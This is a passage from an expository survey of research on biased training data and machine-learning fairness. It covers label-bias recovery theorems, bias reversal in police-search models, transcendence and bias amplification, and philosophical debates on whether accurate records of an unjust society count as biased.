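Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an employer may not need the error rates. In their model, group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. The best possible model accepts the same fraction of each group, and its predictions are wrong at random with the same probability $\eta$ in both. Group A's records are accurate. In group B, each suitable person stays in the data with probability $\beta_+$ and each unsuitable person with probability $\beta_-$. Each remaining suitable person in group B then gets the wrong label with probability $\nu$.

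Ordinary training minimizes the model's errors on the records. Suppose managers had wrongly rejected 60% of B's 250 suitable people, so that the records labeled 150 of them "unsuitable" and 100 "suitable". Counted against the records, accepting all 250 would produce 150 errors and rejecting them all would produce 100, so the model would reject everyone in B.

Blum and Stangl add a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of suitable people in each group:

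$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,B)$$

The constraint has to be checked against the recorded labels during training. Rejecting everyone in B avoids 50 errors, but the model must then reject everyone in A as well, which adds 250. The model with the fewest errors on the recorded labels is therefore the one that accepts everyone who passed, and the employer can find it without knowing the 60% figure. The wrong labels fall on suitable people at random, so those who keep the right label are still typical of the rest. This is why the model satisfies the constraint even on the biased records.

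The theorem says that, with unlimited data, this training recovers the best model if two conditions hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

If the first condition fails, the constrained model rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it accepts everyone. Both conditions hold whenever B is at most a quarter of the population, $\eta$ is below a third, and some correctly labelled suitable people remain, however many others are missing or mislabelled.

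The constraint changes how the model is trained without changing the data. Blum and Stangl also studied a form of restructuring that reweights B's positive records until B has the same ratio of positives to negatives as A. This works against missing positives or wrong labels when either occurs alone, but it can fail when negatives are missing as well. Suppose B has 100 suitable and 300 unsuitable people, but 200 of the unsuitable people are missing from the data and 50 of the suitable ones are labeled negative. Of the 200 remaining records, 50 are positive. That is 25%, the same as before and as in A, so the reweighting changes nothing. But half of the suitable people now have the wrong label, so accepting suitable people fits the labels no better than rejecting them.

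The choice of constraint also matters. If half of B's suitable people are missing from the data, the best model may accept half of the recorded people in A but only a third of those in B. These unequal rates violate demographic parity, so a training procedure that requires parity on the biased data would rule that model out.

The theorem doesn't require knowing the error rates, but it assumes that the two groups are equally suitable. If the 150 people in B with "unsuitable" on file really were unsuitable, the records would look the same and the constrained model would still accept them. It would then make 150 real errors, while rejecting everyone in B would make 100. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to offences that groups commit at similar rates and for which police arrest them at very different rates, as Mayson found with marijuana.

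Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explained why the method works and extended it. If a person in B has a true chance $q$ of being suitable, their chance of having "suitable" on file is:

$$\tilde q=\frac{(1-\nu)\,q}{q+c\,(1-q)},\qquad c=\beta_-/\beta_+$$

This rises whenever $q$ rises. The bias changes the scores in B but not their order, so the repair only requires finding the right cut-off.

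Blum and Stangl had assumed that everyone's label is equally unpredictable. Sharma and Deshpande proved that the result still holds if unpredictability varies from person to person, up to a limit below one half. For data of any shape, they proved recovery only for people whose outcomes are fairly predictable, and only if the best model already gives those people equal opportunity. A further version covers any type of model, provided the best one is fair and remains the best after small changes to the data. The last condition limits how unevenly the data can lose people. If the best model tolerates changes of 5%, suitable and unsuitable people in group B must remain in the data at rates that differ by no more than about 5%. The data may therefore lose most of group B only if they lose both kinds of people at nearly the same rate. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call these models of bias too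 simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

### Repairs that aim at a norm

Varoquaux defines bias as a gap between the available data and the desired behaviour, and concludes that no universal correction exists. By that definition, a repair can aim to meet a standard of fair treatment instead of matching the truth.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the smallest change to a dataset's distribution that makes it "ideal", meaning that the most accurate model is also exactly fair, however the different kinds of error are weighted. Suppose test scores follow bell curves, and suitable people in group A score 20 points higher on average than unsuitable ones, with a spread of 10 points. The gap is twice the spread, and in an ideal distribution the same must be true in group B. The ratio between the spreads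 of suitable and unsuitable people must also match across the groups, and so must the share of suitable people. A widely used weighting scheme by Kamiran and Calders already equalises that share. The nearest ideal distribution can be found efficiently when the data follow a known family of curves, but the general problem is intractable. In their experiments, the changes improved fairness without making predictions less useful. However, the method does not use the cause of the distortion, so the nearest ideal distribution may not be the true one.

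*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) takes a causal approach. Its example is a dataset on hiring for manual labour in which men are more likely to get the job than equally strong women. Sex may affect strength, and strength may legitimately affect hiring, but sex should not affect hiring in any other way. Earlier methods needed a diagram of which columns cause which, or enforced statistical independence so crudely that they could produce data in which every man was strong and every woman weak.

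CausalPre needs no diagram, but a person must first sort the columns into four kinds:

- Sensitive columns, such as sex.
- Inadmissible columns, which carry sensitive information and should not affect the decision.
- Admissible columns, which may affect the decision even if a sensitive one influences them.
- Additional columns, which have nothing to do with the sensitive ones.

The method estimates how the columns other than the label vary together, and aims to preserve those relationships. It then estimates how the label depends on the admissible and additional columns alone, and alters the records to fit. Zheng and colleagues report that models trained on the altered data were fair by their causal definition and still predicted well. The fairness guarantee assumes that statistical independence in the data matches the underlying causal structure, and that the model trained afterwards fits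 the data closely. It also depends on sorting the columns correctly. If someone files postcode under "additional" when it indicates ethnicity, postcode can still influence the label.

In the employer's table, with group treated as sensitive and the test result as admissible, this approach would pool the two groups. Of the 500 people who passed, 400 (80%) are recorded as suitable, so the repaired data would mark 200 people in each group as suitable. This treats the groups equally, but if managers really had rejected 40% of B's suitable people, the true figure would be 250 in each group, and the repair would have removed 50 correct labels from A.

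### What someone has to supply

All these repairs need outside information, or an assumption in its place. The hospital had its admission dates, and UK Biobank had the census. Re-examining a sample of the rejected applicants could provide an error rate. It is harder to check whether two groups are equally suitable, and deciding which columns may influence a decision is a moral judgement. If the aim is to recover the truth, the data must also retain some trace of what the distortion hid.

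## The view that a model need not mirror its data

A model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data even when nobody has corrected the data. The model may be less biased than the people who produced the data, more biased, or sometimes biased in the opposite direction. The outcome depends on how the data were produced and what the developers train the model to predict.

### Bias reversal

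Two economists, Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, examined the slogan in Mayson's title by working out what a program would learn from biased police searches. In their account, an officer sees some things about a pedestrian that go into the records, such as age, place and time. Call these $X$. The officer also sees behaviour, $U$, that nobody records. From these and the pedestrian's race, $R$, the officer estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband ($Y=1$), and searches if:

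$$P(Y=1\mid X,U,R)\ge c-\tau R$$

Here $R$ is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The threshold for white pedestrians is $c$, and $\tau$ measures the officers' bias. If $\tau$ is zero, everyone faces the same threshold. The larger $\tau$ is, the less suspicion officers need to search a Black pedestrian. The data contain outcomes only for people who were searched, because nobody finds out what the others were carrying. A developer then trains a program on those searches to predict contraband from $X$ and $R$.

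According to Theorem 1, as $\tau$ rises, the program's predicted risk for Black pedestrians with any given recorded features falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white pedestrians do not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, because the more the officers discriminate against a group, the more the program favours it.

Suppose each person in one half of a group has a 10% chance of carrying contraband, and each person in the other half has a 30% chance. Officers can tell the halves apart only by behaviour that the data don't record. The true average is 20%. Officers with a 20% threshold search only the riskier half, so the program learns a risk of 30% and applies it to the whole group. Officers with a 5% threshold search everyone, so the program learns 20%. The proof of the theorem uses the same reasoning. Lowering the threshold adds people who seem less risky than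 those already being searched, so the average among those searched cannot rise.

Suppose that white and Black pedestrians both fit this description, but officers use the 20% threshold for white people and the 5% threshold for Black people. The program will rate white pedestrians as riskier, although the groups are identical. Its estimates will be accurate for Black pedestrians, whom officers search too readily, and too high for white pedestrians.

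The result changes if the developer trains the program to predict something else:

| What the program predicts | 20% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether officers search | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, with unsearched people counted as innocent | 15% | 20% |

Theorem 2 covers a program that predicts the search itself. The program's score for Black pedestrians rises or stays the same as the officers become more biased, so it inherits their bias. Developers of hiring software often do the same thing by training a program to predict whom managers hired.

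A developer might instead keep everyone in the data and record unsearched people as carrying nothing. Theorem 3 shows that this program inherits the bias too. In the example, its estimate is correct for the heavily searched group but too low for the other group, because it misses contraband that officers never looked for. The court tools that Mayson criticised resemble this case, because their data record offenders whom the police never arrest as people who did not offend.

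Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation with records from New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme, covering more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept the stops that led to a search and split them at random into two parts. On one part they trained a program to estimate the chance of finding contraband from the recorded features and the officer's stated reason for the stop, which stood in for unrecorded behaviour. In the other part, they treated the half of the searches with estimates below a threshold as if they had never happened. They set different thresholds for the two groups to vary the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%.

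They trained new programs on the results, this time without the officers' reasons. As the simulated bias grew, the program that predicted contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population, while the programs that predicted searches, or counted unsearched people as innocent, placed more Black pedestrians there. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the experiment confirms that the mechanism works in realistic data but does not measure how biased New York's officers were.

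Reversal requires that the behaviour be missing from the records. If the records included it, the program could learn the 10% and 30% risks separately, and searching more of the low-risk half would not lower its estimate for the high-risk half. Reversal also requires accurate search results. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones, the labels are biased and the theorem does not apply. The program also needs data on each pedestrian's group, or other features from which it can infer the group. Without either, the gap between its average predictions for the two groups can move in either direction.

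The theorem compares different levels of police bias and does not show that any of the resulting programs is fair. In hiring, for example, a prejudiced manager sets a higher bar for hiring members of a group, whereas prejudiced police set a lower threshold for searching them. Suppose half of the group has a 50% chance of doing the job well and the other half has a 90% chance. A manager who hires everyone with at least a 40% chance takes the whole group, and a program trained on their performance learns the true average of 70%. A manager who requires 60% takes only the stronger half, and the program learns 90%. The prejudice makes the program more favourable to the group but less accurate.

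*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares how much a firm would earn from applicants in the disadvantaged group using two kinds of program. The program that predicts performance among those hired earns the firm more unless prejudice in the old hiring decisions exceeds a certain level, above which the program that imitates the manager earns more. An extremely prejudiced manager hires only outstanding people from the group, so a program that learns from their performance greatly overestimates how well the group's other applicants would do.

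### Averaging independent errors

A model can also be more accurate than every person who supplied its data, if their mistakes differ. Suppose three people label the same yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because three independent answers contain more information than one. If all three people learned the same mistake from the same textbook, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their errors are independent but each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

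Generative models, which produce text or other sequences, can take such a vote without anyone counting answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T=1$, the model's probabilities stay as they are. If the model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another, lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the first answer to 84%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 99.98%. At a very low temperature, the model almost always gives the answer that was most common in its data.

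Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied a simple setting where every source is equally likely to answer each question. They proved that a model in this setting can outscore its best source only if it samples at a low temperature. A model that copies the sources' frequencies perfectly gets their average score, which cannot exceed the best source's score. At low temperature the model can exceed it, which they call transcendence.

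They tested the idea on chess, using a database of about a billion games that people played online in 2023. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. On such scales, a player rated 1500 can expect to take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program of known strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500.

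Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move in each position can produce a better game than a typical player would.

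The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Consistent with this, they found that moves varied less in the data from stronger players. However, they could measure this only in common positions, and three datasets are few to base an explanation on. They also say that their results show a model removing errors, and are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

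Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment from chess to text in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Each expert believed the truth about a random 20% of the facts and something false about the rest. A language model trained on the paragraphs of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because, for each fact, about 20 experts gave the same true answer while the other 80 or so were split among many false ones. At a temperature of 1, though, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

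Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so they tried experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. For two sources, they proved that the one who knows more about a subject must also tend to write more about it. Lawyers may well write more about law than other people do, but a prejudice would fade this way only if the people who know better also wrote most of the text about the group concerned, which seems much less likely.

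Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the effects of random and shared errors. He trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was 49%, so training had not favoured the truth.

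Making the models larger did not help. In a later version, models of up to 3 billion parameters still chose the correct solution only about 50% of the time when the alternative followed a consistent false rule. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. Krestnikov also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models did not prefer the originals. The truth did slightly better against one false rule of a different design, for reasons he could not establish, and his models are far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the results suggest that averaging will do little to reduce label bias, where the errors within a group lean the same way.

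### Models that exaggerate their data

Always choosing the most common answer removes mistakes that only a minority of sources make, but it also removes answers that are correct for a minority of cases. In the employer's records, 60% of the people in group B who passed the test are recorded as suitable, so a model that is given the group and test result and predicts the likelier label accepts all of them and closes the gap with group A. If only 40% were recorded as suitable, as in the example for Blum and Stangl's theorem, the model would reject them all, and the gap between the groups would grow from 30 percentage points in the records to 50 in the predictions.

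Researchers call this second outcome bias amplification: the gap between groups is wider in a model's predictions than in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found it in a system that described what people in photographs were doing. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men, but in new pictures the system labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. When a picture leaves the cook's gender unclear, "woman" is the better guess, and a system that aims for accuracy will make that guess every time. A system that recognised the cook's gender in half the pictures and guessed "woman" in the rest would label about 16% of the cooks as men.

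Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7 points across those in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the system's predictions so that the gender ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But because the adjustment aimed for the ratio in the data, even a perfect one would have left the system predicting two women for every man in the kitchen.

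Too few examples of a group can also cause amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies software that marks the work of pupils who are still learning English. If the software is trained on little of their writing, it tends to mark their good answers too low while giving other pupils high marks they don't deserve. The gap between the two groups is then wider in the software's marks than in the teachers' marks. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a basic statistical model trained on the COMPAS dataset amplified the racial disparity in the data by about 21%. This figure is for the model's predictions, not for COMPAS's own scores.

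### How much of the exaggeration comes from the data

Some apparent amplification comes from comparing a model with the wrong part of its data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the program's pictures of engineers. However, people who write captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions specified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The researchers' requests to the program did not mention gender, and among training pictures of engineers whose captions also did not mention it, 10% showed women, the same share as in the program's pictures.

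Across 62 occupations, the program's pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an equal gender ratio than the training pictures. The difference fell to 4.4 points when the researchers compared the program's pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the requests and left out gender. When they used the training captions themselves as requests, the difference almost disappeared. The program had mostly reproduced a pattern in its training data that could not be seen from a simple count.

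More recent work also traces much of the pattern to the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender and race of people across a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. How often each gender appeared with a given concept predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The rest need not come from the models, because the automatic labels contain errors and Stable Diffusion learned from a larger collection than the labelled one.

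Yet the same data, and even the same trained model, can produce different amounts of bias. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the number of steps, and the share of men among its portraits of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. They also trained a small model on pictures of digits, 90% of which had the colour assigned to that digit. The model used the assigned colour less than 90% of the time with few steps and more than 90% of the time with many. Whether such a model amplifies bias therefore depends on its settings. Even the best settings reduced the bias without removing it.

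Other researchers make a stronger claim, that models add biases their data never contained. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a language model for medical notes and found that 65.6% of its significant associations between patient groups and words contradicted the notes it had learned from. For Black patients the figure was 80%. The paper concludes that most of the bias came from the model. But ClinicalBERT's developers started with a model already trained on other text, so the associations may have come from that text. The audit also tested the model by asking it to fill in blanks, which differs from reading doctors' notes. Seshadri and colleagues found this kind of mismatch.

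*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) notes that language models prefer text by language models to text by people, and argues that this bias is unlikely to come from the training data. The commentary concludes that cleaner data would help but probably not be enough. It also describes how amplification could compound. In hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly, and such decisions can become training data for the next model.

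In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that developers' design choices also contribute to a model's bias. A summary by FinRegLab, a research organisation, gives two of her examples. One is the length of training, because a model usually takes longer to learn patterns that appear in few examples. The other is differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to stop anyone extracting an individual's details from the model. The noise hides rare patterns more than common ones, so accuracy may fall most for small groups.

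Hooker accepts that data can be biased, but objects that reweighting or resampling them is expensive and requires developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and to have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that developers rarely have this knowledge, and that even when they do, a model may still act on proxies. Changing the model's design avoids some of that work, since a developer can train a model for longer without knowing anyone's race. But to find out whether longer training helped a particular group, the developer still needs to know who belongs to it, at least in the test data.

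## Is an accurate record of an unequal world biased?

Suppose a developer trains a program to predict who is bad with computers, and the training data label older people that way more often. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes three ways this pattern could arise. The data might have selection bias, if the developer collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media. They might have label bias, if whoever labelled the examples was prejudiced against older people. Or the sample and the labels might both be sound, and older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society treats them.

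Hardly anyone would defend a biased sample or biased labels, but people disagree more about whether accurate data about an unequal world are biased. Johnson asks whether unproblematic data about an unjust society can exist. If they can't, she writes, there is "no alternative to 'garbage in'". Someone who judges data only by their accuracy would reply that an accurate record of an unjust society contains no garbage.

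### Two assumptions about what the records show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace such disagreements to assumptions that people rarely state. They distinguish the qualities that a decision should depend on, the features that someone can record, and the decision itself. A college might want to admit applicants with grit, or perseverance towards a goal. It can't observe grit, so it gives applicants a questionnaire about themselves and uses their scores to decide.

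Friedler and colleagues call a decision procedure $f$ fair if people who are similar in the qualities that matter get similar outcomes:

$$d_P(x,y)\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;d_O(f(x),f(y))\le\epsilon'$$

Here $d_P$ is the distance between two people in those qualities, $d_O$ is the distance between their outcomes, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are small tolerances. Nobody can check this condition directly, because $d_P$ depends on things like grit that nobody can measure exactly. People therefore have to assume something about the hidden qualities, and most methods rely on one of two assumptions:

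- "What you see is what you get" means that differences between people in the records closely match the real differences. In admissions, some combination of grades and test scores would compare applicants' abilities correctly.
- "We're all equal" means that the hidden qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, whatever the records show.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions formally. If $Y$ is the recorded outcome, $Y'$ the true outcome and $Z$ the person's group, the first assumption is that $Y'=Y$, and the second is that $Y'$ is independent of $Z$. They cannot both hold when recorded outcomes differ between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes about students' grades.

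How the employer should treat the data depends on which assumption is true. In the employer's table, 250 people in group A and 150 in group B are recorded as suitable. If the records can be trusted, the employer should leave them unchanged and treat applicants with similar records alike. If the groups are equal, managers misjudged the 100 people in B who passed the test but were marked unsuitable, and the employer should relabel them. Friedler and colleagues describe methods that alter training data this way as attempts to reconstruct the hidden qualities on the assumption that everyone is equal.

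They prove that each treatment achieves its own goal if its own assumption holds. Treating similar records alike is then fair by their definition, and giving every group the same distribution of outcomes then avoids discriminating between groups. (Even accurate records are not enough when the decision is a plain yes or no. Wherever the college puts the cut-off, two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it.)

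Both assumptions can also be false. The records may exaggerate a real difference between the groups. Trusting the records would then favour the stronger group too much, and equalising the groups would favour it too little.

We can't tell from the records whether the 20-percentage-point gap in the employer's table is all distortion, all real, or a mixture.

The answer also depends on which quality the college wants to measure. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that wants applicants who are already high achievers and another that wants those with the greatest potential at birth. A test that measured present ability perfectly would suit the first college, but as a measure of what the second wants, its scores would be biased against anyone who had gone to a bad school.

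### Accurate generalisations about people

Johnson uses the word "bias" in a neutral sense, implying neither error nor injustice. Anyone who draws general conclusions from limited evidence has to assume something that the evidence doesn't settle. For instance, a robot that sees only flat images might work out the shapes of objects by assuming that light comes from above, and it will usually be right. A program can learn that older people are bad with computers by the same procedure it uses to learn to tell skis from snowboards. As with Resnik's nurses, nothing in the procedure distinguishes the objectionable generalisation from the harmless one. Johnson expects programs that make predictions about an unjust society to keep learning such generalisations until the society changes.

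Johnson argues that avoiding criteria that correlate with traits such as gender can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a philosophy department hides applicants' names and judges them by how much they have published. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals, so this criterion puts them at a disadvantage. If the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable way of identifying good candidates, and its other criteria may have the same problem. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. She adds that "accurate" here means agreement with traditional measures of academic success, which may have unfairness built into them.

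*On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) describes a similar dilemma for people. It starts with a CIA training example in which a pilot reports an attack by a Cambodian jet. In tests, the pilot identified jets correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese and the other 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 jets, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so the chance that the attacker was Cambodian is 12/29, or about 41%. Most people guess well over 50% because they ignore the base rate, which is how common each kind of jet is.

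Gendler then discusses John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who hosted a dinner at his Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black, but very few of its members were, so the base rate supported her guess. Gendler argues that people who live in such a society but reject its racial categories must either ignore such facts, and reason less well, or learn them and use mental effort to control the resulting associations. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes her "sad conclusion" that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

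The club is a weak example of that conflict. Every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin wore a suit, so a woman who used all the evidence would have known that he was not an attendant, whatever the base rate. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues more generally that people can avoid the costs Gendler describes, because they may store a stereotype without activating it and can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers it.

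In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes Spencer, a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip less than white diners and cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that he has read the evidence correctly and bears no ill will. Structural racism may have produced evidence that supports racist beliefs. She holds that Spencer wrongs the diner merely by believing they will tip less. On a rival view, he does wrong only if he acts on the belief, for example by giving worse service. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief") also rejects her position and tries to explain away the examples that make it attractive.

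Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, argues that how much evidence a belief needs can depend on what is morally at stake. A statistic strong enough to justify expecting rain might not justify a demeaning belief about a particular person. This doesn't require anyone to deny the average. Applied to a dataset, the view would leave the records unchanged but require more evidence about each individual. The question of whether a belief alone can wrong someone matters less for a lender or a court, because they use a program's predictions to make decisions.

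For those decisions, the most useful reply is that a record can be accurate and still be unfair to use. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that race and sex often help predict whether someone will repay a loan or do a job well, and that the law is right to restrict their use anyway. Courts sometimes say instead that the law restricts their use because they are irrelevant to these outcomes. If Hellman is right, a lender can't justify using a prediction just by showing that it is accurate, and critics can accept that the records are true and still object to what the lender does with them.

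The same reasoning has to cover proxies, but Hellman finds no agreement on what counts as one. On one account, a feature is a proxy for a protected trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that trait. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease would then be a proxy when a life insurer uses it, but a postcode would not be one when a lender uses it, because a postcode also indicates wealth. Johnson proposes instead that a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. That definition includes the postcode but probably not the Facebook group, since people with a disease would support one another in a just society too. Hellman concludes that what counts as a proxy depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. A developer therefore can't use correlations alone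 to decide which columns to treat as proxies.

### When fairness costs accuracy

Johnson's trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on which labels someone uses to measure accuracy. Suppose again that the 100 rejected people in group B were all suitable and came from one college, which no other applicant attended. A model that has learned to reject that college's graduates reproduces the records exactly, while one that accepts everyone who passed the test satisfies demographic parity. The two models score as follows:

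| | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the records | 100% | 90% |
| Model that accepts everyone who passed | 90% | 100% |

Judged by the records, fairness costs 10 percentage points of accuracy. Judged by the truth, it gains 10.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation because real datasets rarely include the true labels. They gave each simulated person a group, some other features, a true label and a recorded label. They assumed that everyone is equal, so they made the true labels independent of the group. They then produced the recorded labels by corrupting a varying number of the true ones.

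They created one dataset from scratch. For another, they took the COMPAS reoffending records, treated the existing labels as true, and added bias to them. Because recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups in the COMPAS data, they also made a version of the test data in which they dropped people until the rates matched.

They compared an ordinary model with three that aim for equal selection rates. One reweighted the training data. Another added a penalty for unequal rates in the training data. The third applied the penalty to a large set of extra people whose labels it never saw:

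$$C=(\bar p_P-\bar p_U)^2$$

Here $\bar p_P$ is the average predicted chance of a favourable label in the protected group, and $\bar p_U$ is the average for everyone else. The penalty is zero when the two are equal. The formula contains no labels, so biased labels can't distort the penalty itself.

Wick and colleagues found that the fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels, as earlier research had found. But the fairer models were more accurate when scored on the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added label bias.

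Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this can look circular, since they assumed that the truth was fair and then found that fairness brought models closer to it. They reply that the result was not guaranteed, because a model that guesses at random is also fair. Still, because the simulation relies on that assumption, it shows only that the trade-off can be an illusion, not how often it is one.

In a further test, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) left favourable examples of the protected group out of the training data. The ordinary model became unfair to that group. The two models that enforced fairness on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to everyone else. The model that also used data on the extra people kept selection rates almost equal, because those data had no selection bias and so provided information that the biased training data lacked. In the paper's reviews on the NeurIPS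 website, a referee called the assumption that such data are fair a critical limitation.

*ABCFair* (2024) later found the same reversal outside simulation, in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy seemed to fall when measured against those labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that did best on the biased labels, the usual comparison, did worse on the unbiased ones, so developers who rely on that comparison may choose the wrong method.

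The trade-off is real when the groups really differ. Suppose the employer's records are correct, so that 50% of A and 30% of B are suitable. A model that satisfies demographic parity accepts the same share, $a$, of each group. It must misjudge at least $|a-0.5|$ of A and $|a-0.3|$ of B, and because the groups are the same size, its overall error rate is:

$$\text{error}\ge\tfrac12|a-0.5|+\tfrac12|a-0.3|\ge 0.1$$

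Any such model therefore misjudges at least 100 of the 1,000 applicants. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved a related result about models trained only for accuracy. In many settings, the closer such a model's scores come to the best possible accuracy, the more they violate demographic parity.

Wick and colleagues tested their models on COMPAS data without first making the groups' rates equal. Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy on the labels they had treated as true when there was little label bias, but increased it when there was enough. Whether fairness reduces accuracy in a real case therefore depends on how much of the recorded gap between groups is real.

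### What evidence can settle

The size of the real gap is a factual question, though a hard one. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American test-takers. This is a reason not to take the scores at face value. The employer could hire some of the 100 rejected applicants and see how they do.

Such evidence can refute "we're all equal" as a claim about the groups. But Friedler and colleagues point out that some people mean something else by it. These people accept that the groups may differ now, attribute the difference to things outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and conclude that decision-makers should treat the groups as equal anyway. No measurement could refute that conclusion, because it is a rule about how to act. The mathematics is the same in either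 case, so two people can ask for the same change to a dataset for different reasons. If a careful trial then showed that the employer's records were right, only the person who had made the factual claim would withdraw the request.

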